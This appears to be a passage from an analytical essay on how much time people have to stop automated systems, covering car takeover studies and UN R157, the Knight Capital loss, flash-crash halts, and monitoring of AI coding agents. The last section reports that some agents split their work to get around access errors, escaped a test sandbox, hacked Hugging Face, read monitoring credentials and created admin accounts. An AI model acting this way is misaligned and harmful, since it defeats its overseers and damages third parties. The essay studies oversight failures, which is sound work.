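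Researchers call the time between the request and that limit the time budget. The budget starts when the alert has already reached the driver, so it corresponds to lead time plus execution time (L + e). Takeover time is the required time, H. If a car is 7 seconds from an obstacle when it makes the request, and the driver takes 3 seconds to respond and another 3 to change lanes, the margin is 1 second.

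### Hands on the wheel and the first deliberate input

Researchers usually define takeover time as ending when manual driving starts, but they disagree about when that is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two interpretations. Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others stop at the driver's first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%.

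Liang and colleagues prefer to measure how long drivers take to make a conscious input. Drivers get their hands back to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so that time is a poor measure of how long they need to think. The threshold for a conscious input, a 2-degree turn of the wheel, is only a rough sign of intention, though, because a driver who grabs the wheel clumsily can also turn it that far.

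In *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020), drivers on average looked at the road about 1.1 seconds after the takeover request and began to steer or use the pedals after about 2.3 seconds.

A driver who has responded to a takeover request may still not have the car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. If researchers measured only response time, they would count these as completed takeovers.

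### What the experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

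To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across all the experiments, and fitted a statistical model to the whole set. In the model's baseline, a Level 3 car audibly asks the driver to take over 8 seconds or less before a collision. The driver is looking away from the road at something they aren't holding, and has no other traffic to consider. The table shows the model's estimates when only one condition changes.

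| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 |
| Level 2 car, so the driver should be watching the road | 1.62 |
| Request also vibrates against the driver's body | 1.80 |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 |
| Driver must take other vehicles into account | 2.58 |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 |
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency, such as 8 to 15 seconds to a collision | 2.75 |
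| Low urgency, such as 15 seconds or more to a collision | 3.43 |

Holding a device adds more than half a second to a driver's takeover time, partly because moving an arm back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

Drivers also got faster with practice, taking over about a second sooner the second time than the first. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so their average takeover times may be too short for a driver who gets a first request after months of owning the car.

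Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time often depends more on how quickly people think they need to act than on how quickly they can. An older driver with slower reactions may still take over promptly out of caution.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, on a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour while they either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. The car prompted them to take over in ordinary traffic, with no hazard ahead and no urgency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower and varied more.

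Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers shouldn't use timings from emergencies for routine handoffs, such as leaving a motorway. According to Claims Journal, they warned that a lead time as short as 7 seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. Those reactions may be acceptable when they avoid a crash, but they are dangerous in normal traffic.

### Less time, worse driving

Drivers respond faster when they have less time to take over. In experiments that compared short and long time budgets, the mean takeover time was 1.35 seconds longer with the long budget. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, so at least some of the extra time is useful.

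In a much-cited early study from 2013, Gold and colleagues compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in cars travelling at 120 kilometres an hour. In 2024 Wu and colleagues tested four budgets of up to 15 seconds. The table combines their results, as reported by Liang and colleagues, with those of Du and colleagues. The last column shows the time an average driver had left for the manoeuvre, which is the budget minus the mean takeover time.

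| Experiment | Time budget (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Gold and colleagues | 7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Du and colleagues | 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Du and colleagues | 7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 11 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 | 3.1 | 11.9 |

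In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers acted 0.8 seconds sooner with 5 seconds' warning than with 7, but had 1.2 seconds less to avoid the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several in which drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering sharply. Gold and colleagues also found that drivers understood the situation poorly even with 7 seconds' warning.

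Du and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a fast response is not necessarily good. In their study, 80 university students each took control eight times, with 4 or 7 seconds' notice. Beforehand, they played a memory game on a tablet, with a $20 bonus for the best players. The car said "Takeover" and switched off its automation at the same moment.

The students took over equally quickly whether they had 4 or 7 seconds, but those with 4 seconds handled the car more roughly. Their peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, averaged 3.4 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 for those with 7 seconds. They also came closer to a collision in the four events that required a lane change. At the closest point, they were on average 1.3 seconds from impact if nothing changed course or speed, compared with 3.0 seconds for the other group.

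Some of that difference is built into the experiment, because drivers with the longer time budget started 3 seconds further away. But the average excludes collisions, so the figures may understate the danger of a short time budget. Judged by response times alone, 4 seconds would have seemed as good as 7.

A harder version of the memory game made drivers feel less ready, and it made them slower to look at the road when oncoming traffic was heavy. But it didn't significantly affect when they took over or how roughly they drove, so this experiment is weaker evidence about mental load than about lead time. Heavy oncoming traffic did bring drivers closer to a collision.

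### The slowest drivers and the road records

The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common approximation for response times in which a few people take much longer than the rest, about 8% would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10.

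The slowest takeovers probably take even longer than reported, because researchers usually left out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make times vary more. But they caution against using their results to set a safe general time budget, since an accident may come from a one-in-100,000 response, such as from a driver who has fallen asleep.

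In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton asked designers to accommodate the full range of drivers. That range depends on what the car lets people do. For *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, researchers let participants sleep in a reclined seat, then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds' notice before the simulated car stopped.

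Road records suggest that drivers respond much faster. Favarò and colleagues collected reports of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's collection, and take the difference as a sign that people behave differently in simulators and real cars.

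That is only one possible explanation. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, and in Zhang's model the estimate is half a second shorter just because a car is Level 2. People may also react more slowly in a simulator because they are in no real danger. The road records therefore don't show that an ordinary driver reading a newspaper could take over in 1.14 seconds.

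### Can a driver have too much time?

Since drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues reject a single fixed budget. They propose that the car estimate how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer added to the predicted takeover time has to cover the manoeuvre itself and any error in the prediction. In one experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen rate. With a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds, a 4-second buffer would give a total budget of 7 seconds.

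Takeover time is difficult to predict. Steering and pedal sensors can show whether a driver is physically ready, and cameras can track the driver's gaze, although they can fail in poor light or when their view is blocked. Devices that infer mental state from heart rate are even less reliable. Predicting the average time would also leave slower drivers too little time, unless the buffer were large enough to cover the extra time they need.

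Sensor range can also limit how much warning a driver gets. If a sensor detects an obstacle 200 metres away, the driver has 5.5 seconds at 130 kilometres an hour and 7.2 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, even if they need longer. A designer who wants to give drivers more time for unexpected obstacles needs a slower car or a better sensor.

Liang and colleagues think the relationship between budget and outcome is an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then gradually decline. Experiments such as Du's provide good support for the improvement, but there is much less evidence for the decline.

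The review lists the time budgets that eleven studies recommend. Eight recommend the longest budget they tested or something longer, and two of those eight tested only one budget. An experiment that tests no budget longer than 7 or 8 seconds cannot show whether 15 seconds would be too long.

Only two of the eleven studies tested lead times longer than 10 seconds. Wan and Wu tested 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10, because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds, the longest they tested. A separate study found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

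The same problem affects Liang's estimate of the best buffer. Subtracting typical takeover times from the recommended budgets gives an average of 6 seconds, a little over twice the average takeover time. But most of the recommended budgets were the longest that the experimenters tested, so the 6 seconds partly reflects which budgets they chose to test.

With a very early request, the driver loses some of the benefit of automation and may find the wait annoying. Huang and Pitts argued that drivers could also mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would be dangerous. But they tested only lead times of 4 and 7 seconds, so their experiment did not measure how people react to a request that comes a minute early.

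False alarms could also be a problem with long notice. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car that gives 60 seconds' notice has to predict road conditions more than 2 kilometres ahead. Some of the hazards will have cleared by the time it arrives, and drivers may learn to wait before taking over. An experiment in which every request turns out to be necessary cannot measure this effect.

For safety alone, a curve that rises and then flattens fits the present evidence better than one that rises and falls. Liang and colleagues partly agree. They expect safety to stay high beyond the peak of their curve, and attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. They call the curve qualitative and propose testing its shape in simulators, with time budgets ranging from very short to excessively long.

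### Ten seconds, then a stop

The main international rule for these handoffs is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads. It originally limited these cars to 60 kilometres an hour. Amendments raising the limit to 130 came into force on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

A later supplement to the regulation covers terminology and lane changes, and the GlobalAutoRegs summary lists no change to the handoff time. In April 2026 Germany proposed amending the regulation to add duties for approval authorities to inform one another.

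Under the 2023 text, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers 36.1 metres a second, or 361 metres in 10 seconds. Its stopping distance is then

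speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 36.1² ÷ 8 = 163 metres

The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake, although the regulation allows it to slow down earlier.

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car issues the demand and suspends films or other activities on its own screens | 0 |
| 4 | The car must have escalated the warning by now | 144 |
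| 10 | The minimum-risk manoeuvre may begin | 361 |
| 19 | The car stops | 524 |

At the original limit of 60 kilometres an hour, the same sequence would take 14 seconds and 201 metres.

In Du's experiment, the automation had already switched off, so the driver had to act before a collision. Under the regulation, the car should come to a stop if the driver does not take over within 10 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds at 70 miles an hour, by which time a car following this sequence would have been stationary for about 8 seconds. The 10 seconds therefore does not need to be long enough for every driver, provided that stopping is safe.

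Before a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue a takeover demand early enough that it can stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 kilometres an hour with normal braking, that means at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be less than 10 seconds before it reaches the hazard. If a collision becomes imminent, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself, with full braking if necessary.

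A severe failure may leave the car unable to meet the regulation's requirements. The car may then start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately, which gives the driver less time to take over.

Under the regulation, the driver can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel alone counts only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is stricter than the measure of physical readiness used in some experiments, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding why the car asked them to take over.

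The car must continually check for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking and head movements, so that it does not hand control to someone who is asleep. If it has found fewer than two such signs in the previous 30 seconds, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous. The regulation requires the car to turn on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. A car that cannot change lanes has to stop in its own lane, where other vehicles may be approaching at 130 kilometres an hour. Even so, some researchers would use automatic stops more often. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two studies in which drivers found it almost impossible to regain stable control in certain situations. For those situations, the researchers recommended stopping the car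 without asking the driver to take over.

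## Automated trading and the market halt

A faulty trading program can lose money on its first order and every order after that, whereas a car 200 metres from an obstacle cannot hit it for several seconds. The time a firm has to stop the program therefore depends on how fast the program loses money and how much the firm can afford to lose. If a fault costs $10 million a minute and the firm can survive a loss of $50 million, it has five minutes from the first bad trade.

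### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

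The fault was in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done this job, counting the shares so that it stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed replacement code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code responded to the same flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the missed server, they started the old function, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was full.

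The first warnings came at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. Some orders for early trading caused Knight's systems to send staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so reporting delay took up the full 89 minutes.

The faulty code then turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

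Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even if they grew at only a tenth of that rate at first, an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about 8 seconds.

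Knight's technology team instead tried to find the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began sending unwanted orders too.

Knight's team tried to repair the router, which was harder than disconnecting it because they had to understand the fault first. To disconnect it, they only needed to know that it was sending orders it shouldn't. Disconnecting it would have delayed customers' orders, a real drawback for a router that handled about 1% of US share trading. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which meant that the default was to keep trading.

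A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. The table shows how much an earlier stop would have saved at that rate.

| Minutes before the router stops | Loss ($ million) | Saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 450 |
| 5 | 51 | 409 |
| 15 | 153 | 307 |
| 30 | 307 | 153 |
| 45 | 460 | 0 |

Knight's rate of loss almost certainly varied. The failed repair spread the fault to more servers, and Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. Both effects suggest that Knight lost money more slowly than average in the early minutes. If so, stopping after 5 minutes would have saved more than $409 million. Knight's loss came from the positions it was left holding, so the final figure also depended partly on what happened to those positions after the router stopped.

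At 1,500 trades a second, the only practical check on orders is an automatic one. Brokers cannot have a person approve each order the way a bank might hold a suspicious payment or a programmer might review a software agent's command. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

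Knight also had a smaller warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points at its worst, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

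The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4 billion. Its target was 9% of the trading volume, so it sold faster when other traders traded more. This was dangerous in a panic because volume can rise sharply even when few people want to buy and hold. In the half hour around the crash, volume was ten times its average.

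| Time (pm) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts |
| Last four and a half minutes before the pause | The price fell about 5% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computers paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and prices stabilised |
| Next three minutes | The price rose more than 40 points, from 1,056.75 to 1,097 |
| 2:51 | The selling program stopped |

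The contract counts and the times of the pause come from the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). The program's stopping time comes from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the prices after the pause come from CME Group.

CME's mechanism, Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would carry the price too far. Many traders leave these orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When one executes in a market with few buyers, it can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute, according to IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011).

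Five seconds is too little time for a person to work out why a market is falling. The signaller at Ladbroke Grove needed about 18 seconds to respond to a situation he had trained for. A trader who had already decided to buy might have had time to send the order, but probably not to reconsider a strategy.

Computers could do much more than people during the five-second pause. The official report, reposted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), concludes that a pause can let people reassess their strategies and let algorithms reset their parameters. Five seconds gave hardly anyone time to think, so the benefit must have come mainly from interrupting the algorithms. While trading was stopped, buying programs could place orders that no sale could use up, so the market reopened with more buyers than before.

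CME Group (2010) credited the pause with leading to the rally that restored balance in the share markets that day, and called for similar brief pauses elsewhere. CME was praising its own product, however, and the price might have turned at about that point without the pause. One crash is not enough evidence to rule that out. But the large seller kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on the seller's program stopping.

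The market was still fragile afterwards. CFTC staff reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders than before were waiting at nearby prices, according to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*.

The pause also covered only the futures. At about 2:45, buyers for individual shares began to disappear. Some shares sold at "stub quotes", which dealers post only because they must quote something and which can be as low as a penny. Shares had no matching pause, so the worst trades in some of them came after the futures had begun to recover.

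### Price bands and longer halts

After the crash, the exchanges first tried pausing trading in individual stocks whose prices had moved too far. They then proposed replacing those pauses with price bands, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent. The pauses started after a stock had traded at an extreme price, whereas the bands are meant to prevent such trades.

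The middle of the band is the average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others, for most of the day. A share in one of the largest companies with an average price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

If sellers' best offer falls to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. The limit state ends if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and may extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' agreement on these "limit up-limit down" rules.

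This arrangement deals with a brief shortage of buyers before it gives people time to think. Fifteen seconds is plenty of time for a trading program to respond, but barely enough for a person who is already watching the stock. Five minutes is enough to read a company announcement, call a colleague or find a fault in one's own software.

Most limit states do not lead to a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, about one pause for every nine limit states and an average of roughly 43 pauses per trading day. If every limit state had led to a pause, there would have been nearly 390 a day, many of them for gaps that buyers could fill in seconds.

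A separate rule stops the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

| Rule | Trigger | Time it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Limit state | Best offer reaches the lower band, or best bid reaches the upper one | Up to 15 seconds |
| Single-stock pause | The limit state lasts 15 seconds | 5 minutes, which the exchange may extend by 5 |
| First market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% | 15 minutes |
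| Second market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| Market closure | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

(The two 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 pm.)

None of these rules would reliably have stopped Knight, so a broker has to limit its own orders. The bands limit the price of a trade but not the number of trades, and they move with the market. A stock that drifts 10% over 45 minutes moves only about 1% in each five-minute period, so it might never reach a 5% band.

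European rules put more of that duty on the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue ("kill functionality"). The firm's monitoring systems must also produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Trading venues have the same deadline, which Britain has kept in its version of the rules, published by the FCA as *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*.

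The five-second rule caps part of the reporting delay, and the kill function keeps execution time short. At Knight's average rate, a firm would lose about $850,000 before the alert appeared. If a person then took five minutes to decide, the firm would lose another $51 million, so almost all the remaining loss would come from the required time. A firm can shorten that time by deciding beforehand which alerts justify an immediate stop.

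Cancelling orders also cannot undo completed trades, and Knight's orders were executing by the million. A kill switch that cancelled the waiting orders would have helped only if it also stopped the router from sending new ones, and Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought.

Several US exchanges plan to start trading shares overnight on 6 December 2026. Overnight trading now takes place on smaller private venues and makes up about 0.9% of US share volume, according to SEC staff figures in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price bands from 9 pm to 4 am, generally 20% above and below two recent prices. For shares at $1 or more, the band must also extend at least $3 each way. If both recent prices were $10, a share could trade between $7 and $13.

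Unlike in the daytime, reaching the overnight band will not pause trading automatically. Trading will continue inside the band unless the exchange that lists the stock calls a halt, which lasts until the overnight session ends. This avoids repeatedly halting stocks that have few traders at night, but it relies on exchange staff to notice when the band is causing harm.

A price band does harm when a company's value has changed and the band stops trading from reaching the new price. In Nasdaq's letter proposing the overnight rules, *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges concede that bands could interfere with such price changes. But they argue that the bands would materially affect only a minority of stocks, and that protection from erroneous trades in a thin market outweighs this harm. The bands end at 4 am so that prices can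 respond freely to the company announcements that often come before the market opens.

### The rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to halts is that they may cause the panic they are meant to calm. Suppose a trader plans to sell this afternoon, and the market has fallen 6%. If a further 1% fall will halt trading, the trader has a reason to sell now. When many traders sell early, they push the market into the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that halts could increase price swings by making traders trade earlier.

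In the best-known example, China introduced a rule on 4 January 2016 that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of the opening, and it hit the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

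The magnet effect predicts that speed, because after the first halt anyone who still wanted to sell had to act before the index fell another 2 percentage points or wait until the next day. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was weakening, and a temporary ban on share sales by large holders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no halts in force, the index fell again, by about 5%. The rule therefore cannot explain all the selling, though it may well explain why the index fell the last 2 points so quickly.

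The US market-wide halts of March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, had a different result. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

These four days are good evidence against a rush after the first halt, but much weaker evidence about a rush before it. Three of the halts came within about six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came almost immediately, because prices had already fallen before regular trading began. Traders had a whole morning to watch the index approach the threshold only on 18 March, when the halt came just before 1 pm. The exchanges were also judging their own rule, so their assessment was not independent.

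The design of the two systems probably accounts for part of the difference. China put its thresholds 2 percentage points apart, and the second one shut traders out until the next day. The American thresholds are 6 points apart, and a trader who fails to sell before the second one usually has to wait only 15 minutes. The threshold that closes the US market for the day is 13 points below the first halt. Traders have less reason to hurry when the next halt is further away and shorter.

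Only about one in nine limit states in single-stock bands led to a pause in 2025. This is some evidence that reaching a band doesn't reliably set off a rush to sell, because if it did, most limit states should last the full 15 seconds as offers piled up. But traders may still rush to sell before the price reaches the band, and a limit state can end because sellers cancel their offers, not only because they find buyers.

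Stop Logic may avoid the problem almost entirely. It depends on stop-loss orders that other traders cannot see, so they would find a pause hard to predict, and a five-second wait gives them little reason to try. The coming overnight halts will be long, and also hard to predict because an exchange will use its judgement instead of a published threshold. Even so, a trader who sees orders piling up at the band may guess that a halt is near and will last until morning. The exchanges expect to report on how the overnight rules work after the first full quarter of trading.

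## AI agents and the people who watch them

A trading program does one kind of thing, so a broker can stop it automatically once its positions pass a set limit. An AI coding agent edits files, runs commands and contacts other computers. The same command can be routine in one task and harmful in another, so whoever oversees the agent has to understand what it is doing before deciding whether to stop it. Agents also produce far more activity than people can review, so OpenAI has other AI models review it first and pass suspicious cases to its staff.

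### Reviewing sessions after they end

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. The model could read the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and every command it had run. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, then sent them to people.

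Suppose an agent works for two hours and wrongly deletes a database after ten minutes. The review starts when the session ends, 110 minutes after the deletion, and can take another 30 minutes, so the alert may arrive 140 minutes after the deletion. That is too late to prevent the loss, however fast the reviewer is, but the reviewer can still restore the database from a backup. If the company overwrites its backups 24 hours after a deletion, the reviewer has nearly 22 hours to do this.

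OpenAI also used the alerts to correct the agents' instructions. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting its work into small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. It then switched to a permitted approach. Staff found that the wording of their prompt had encouraged the workarounds. After they rewrote it, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

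The monitor raised few enough alerts for people to handle. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Staff who were deliberately testing the monitor caused many of them.

A low number is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but employees probably notice the more obvious ones. OpenAI said that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents took them.

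### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it applies to its products, and the agents looked for the answers online. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time.

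| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 32 days |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage the night before, and staff take the compromised service offline | 8 days |
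| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 2 days |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | A day at most |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 3 days 16 hours |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers | Under 13 hours |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | About a day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | 3 days |
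| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | 3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face incident | The next day |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the company's monitoring inadequate because OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

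The problem between 8 and 19 July was late detection. OpenAI's report lists no alert between those dates, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on this evaluation. The 19 July alert came 7 days and 20 hours after the first command on a Hugging Face server, when the intrusion had been over for days. A faster response would not have helped Hugging Face, because responders received no alert while the intrusion was under way.

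The earlier warnings arrived in time. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym. They found that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal software service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The responders understood the activity fairly well but decided to let the run continue. They may have thought it normal for a hacking test to set off a security alarm.

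The late-May observation failed in a different way. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. In a similar failure, Knight Capital's staff left 97 warning emails unread.

On 5 July, staff acted more firmly by taking the service offline, withdrawing the agents' credentials and building a replacement. But they restarted the evaluations within two days, and the agents were back on the internet within another day. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises the security team for not adding enough monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting the service. The criticism seems fair, because a company that restarts a test after an escape can expect the agents to try again.

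OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says they "should have". Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, since staff could have fixed one weakness and resumed, as they did in July. But it would have given them two weeks to investigate with the agents switched off.

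The 19 July alert came while agents were still active inside OpenAI's network, but staff did not begin to stop them for another five and a half hours, and the delay was harmful. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs, an agent solved the problem the test had set.

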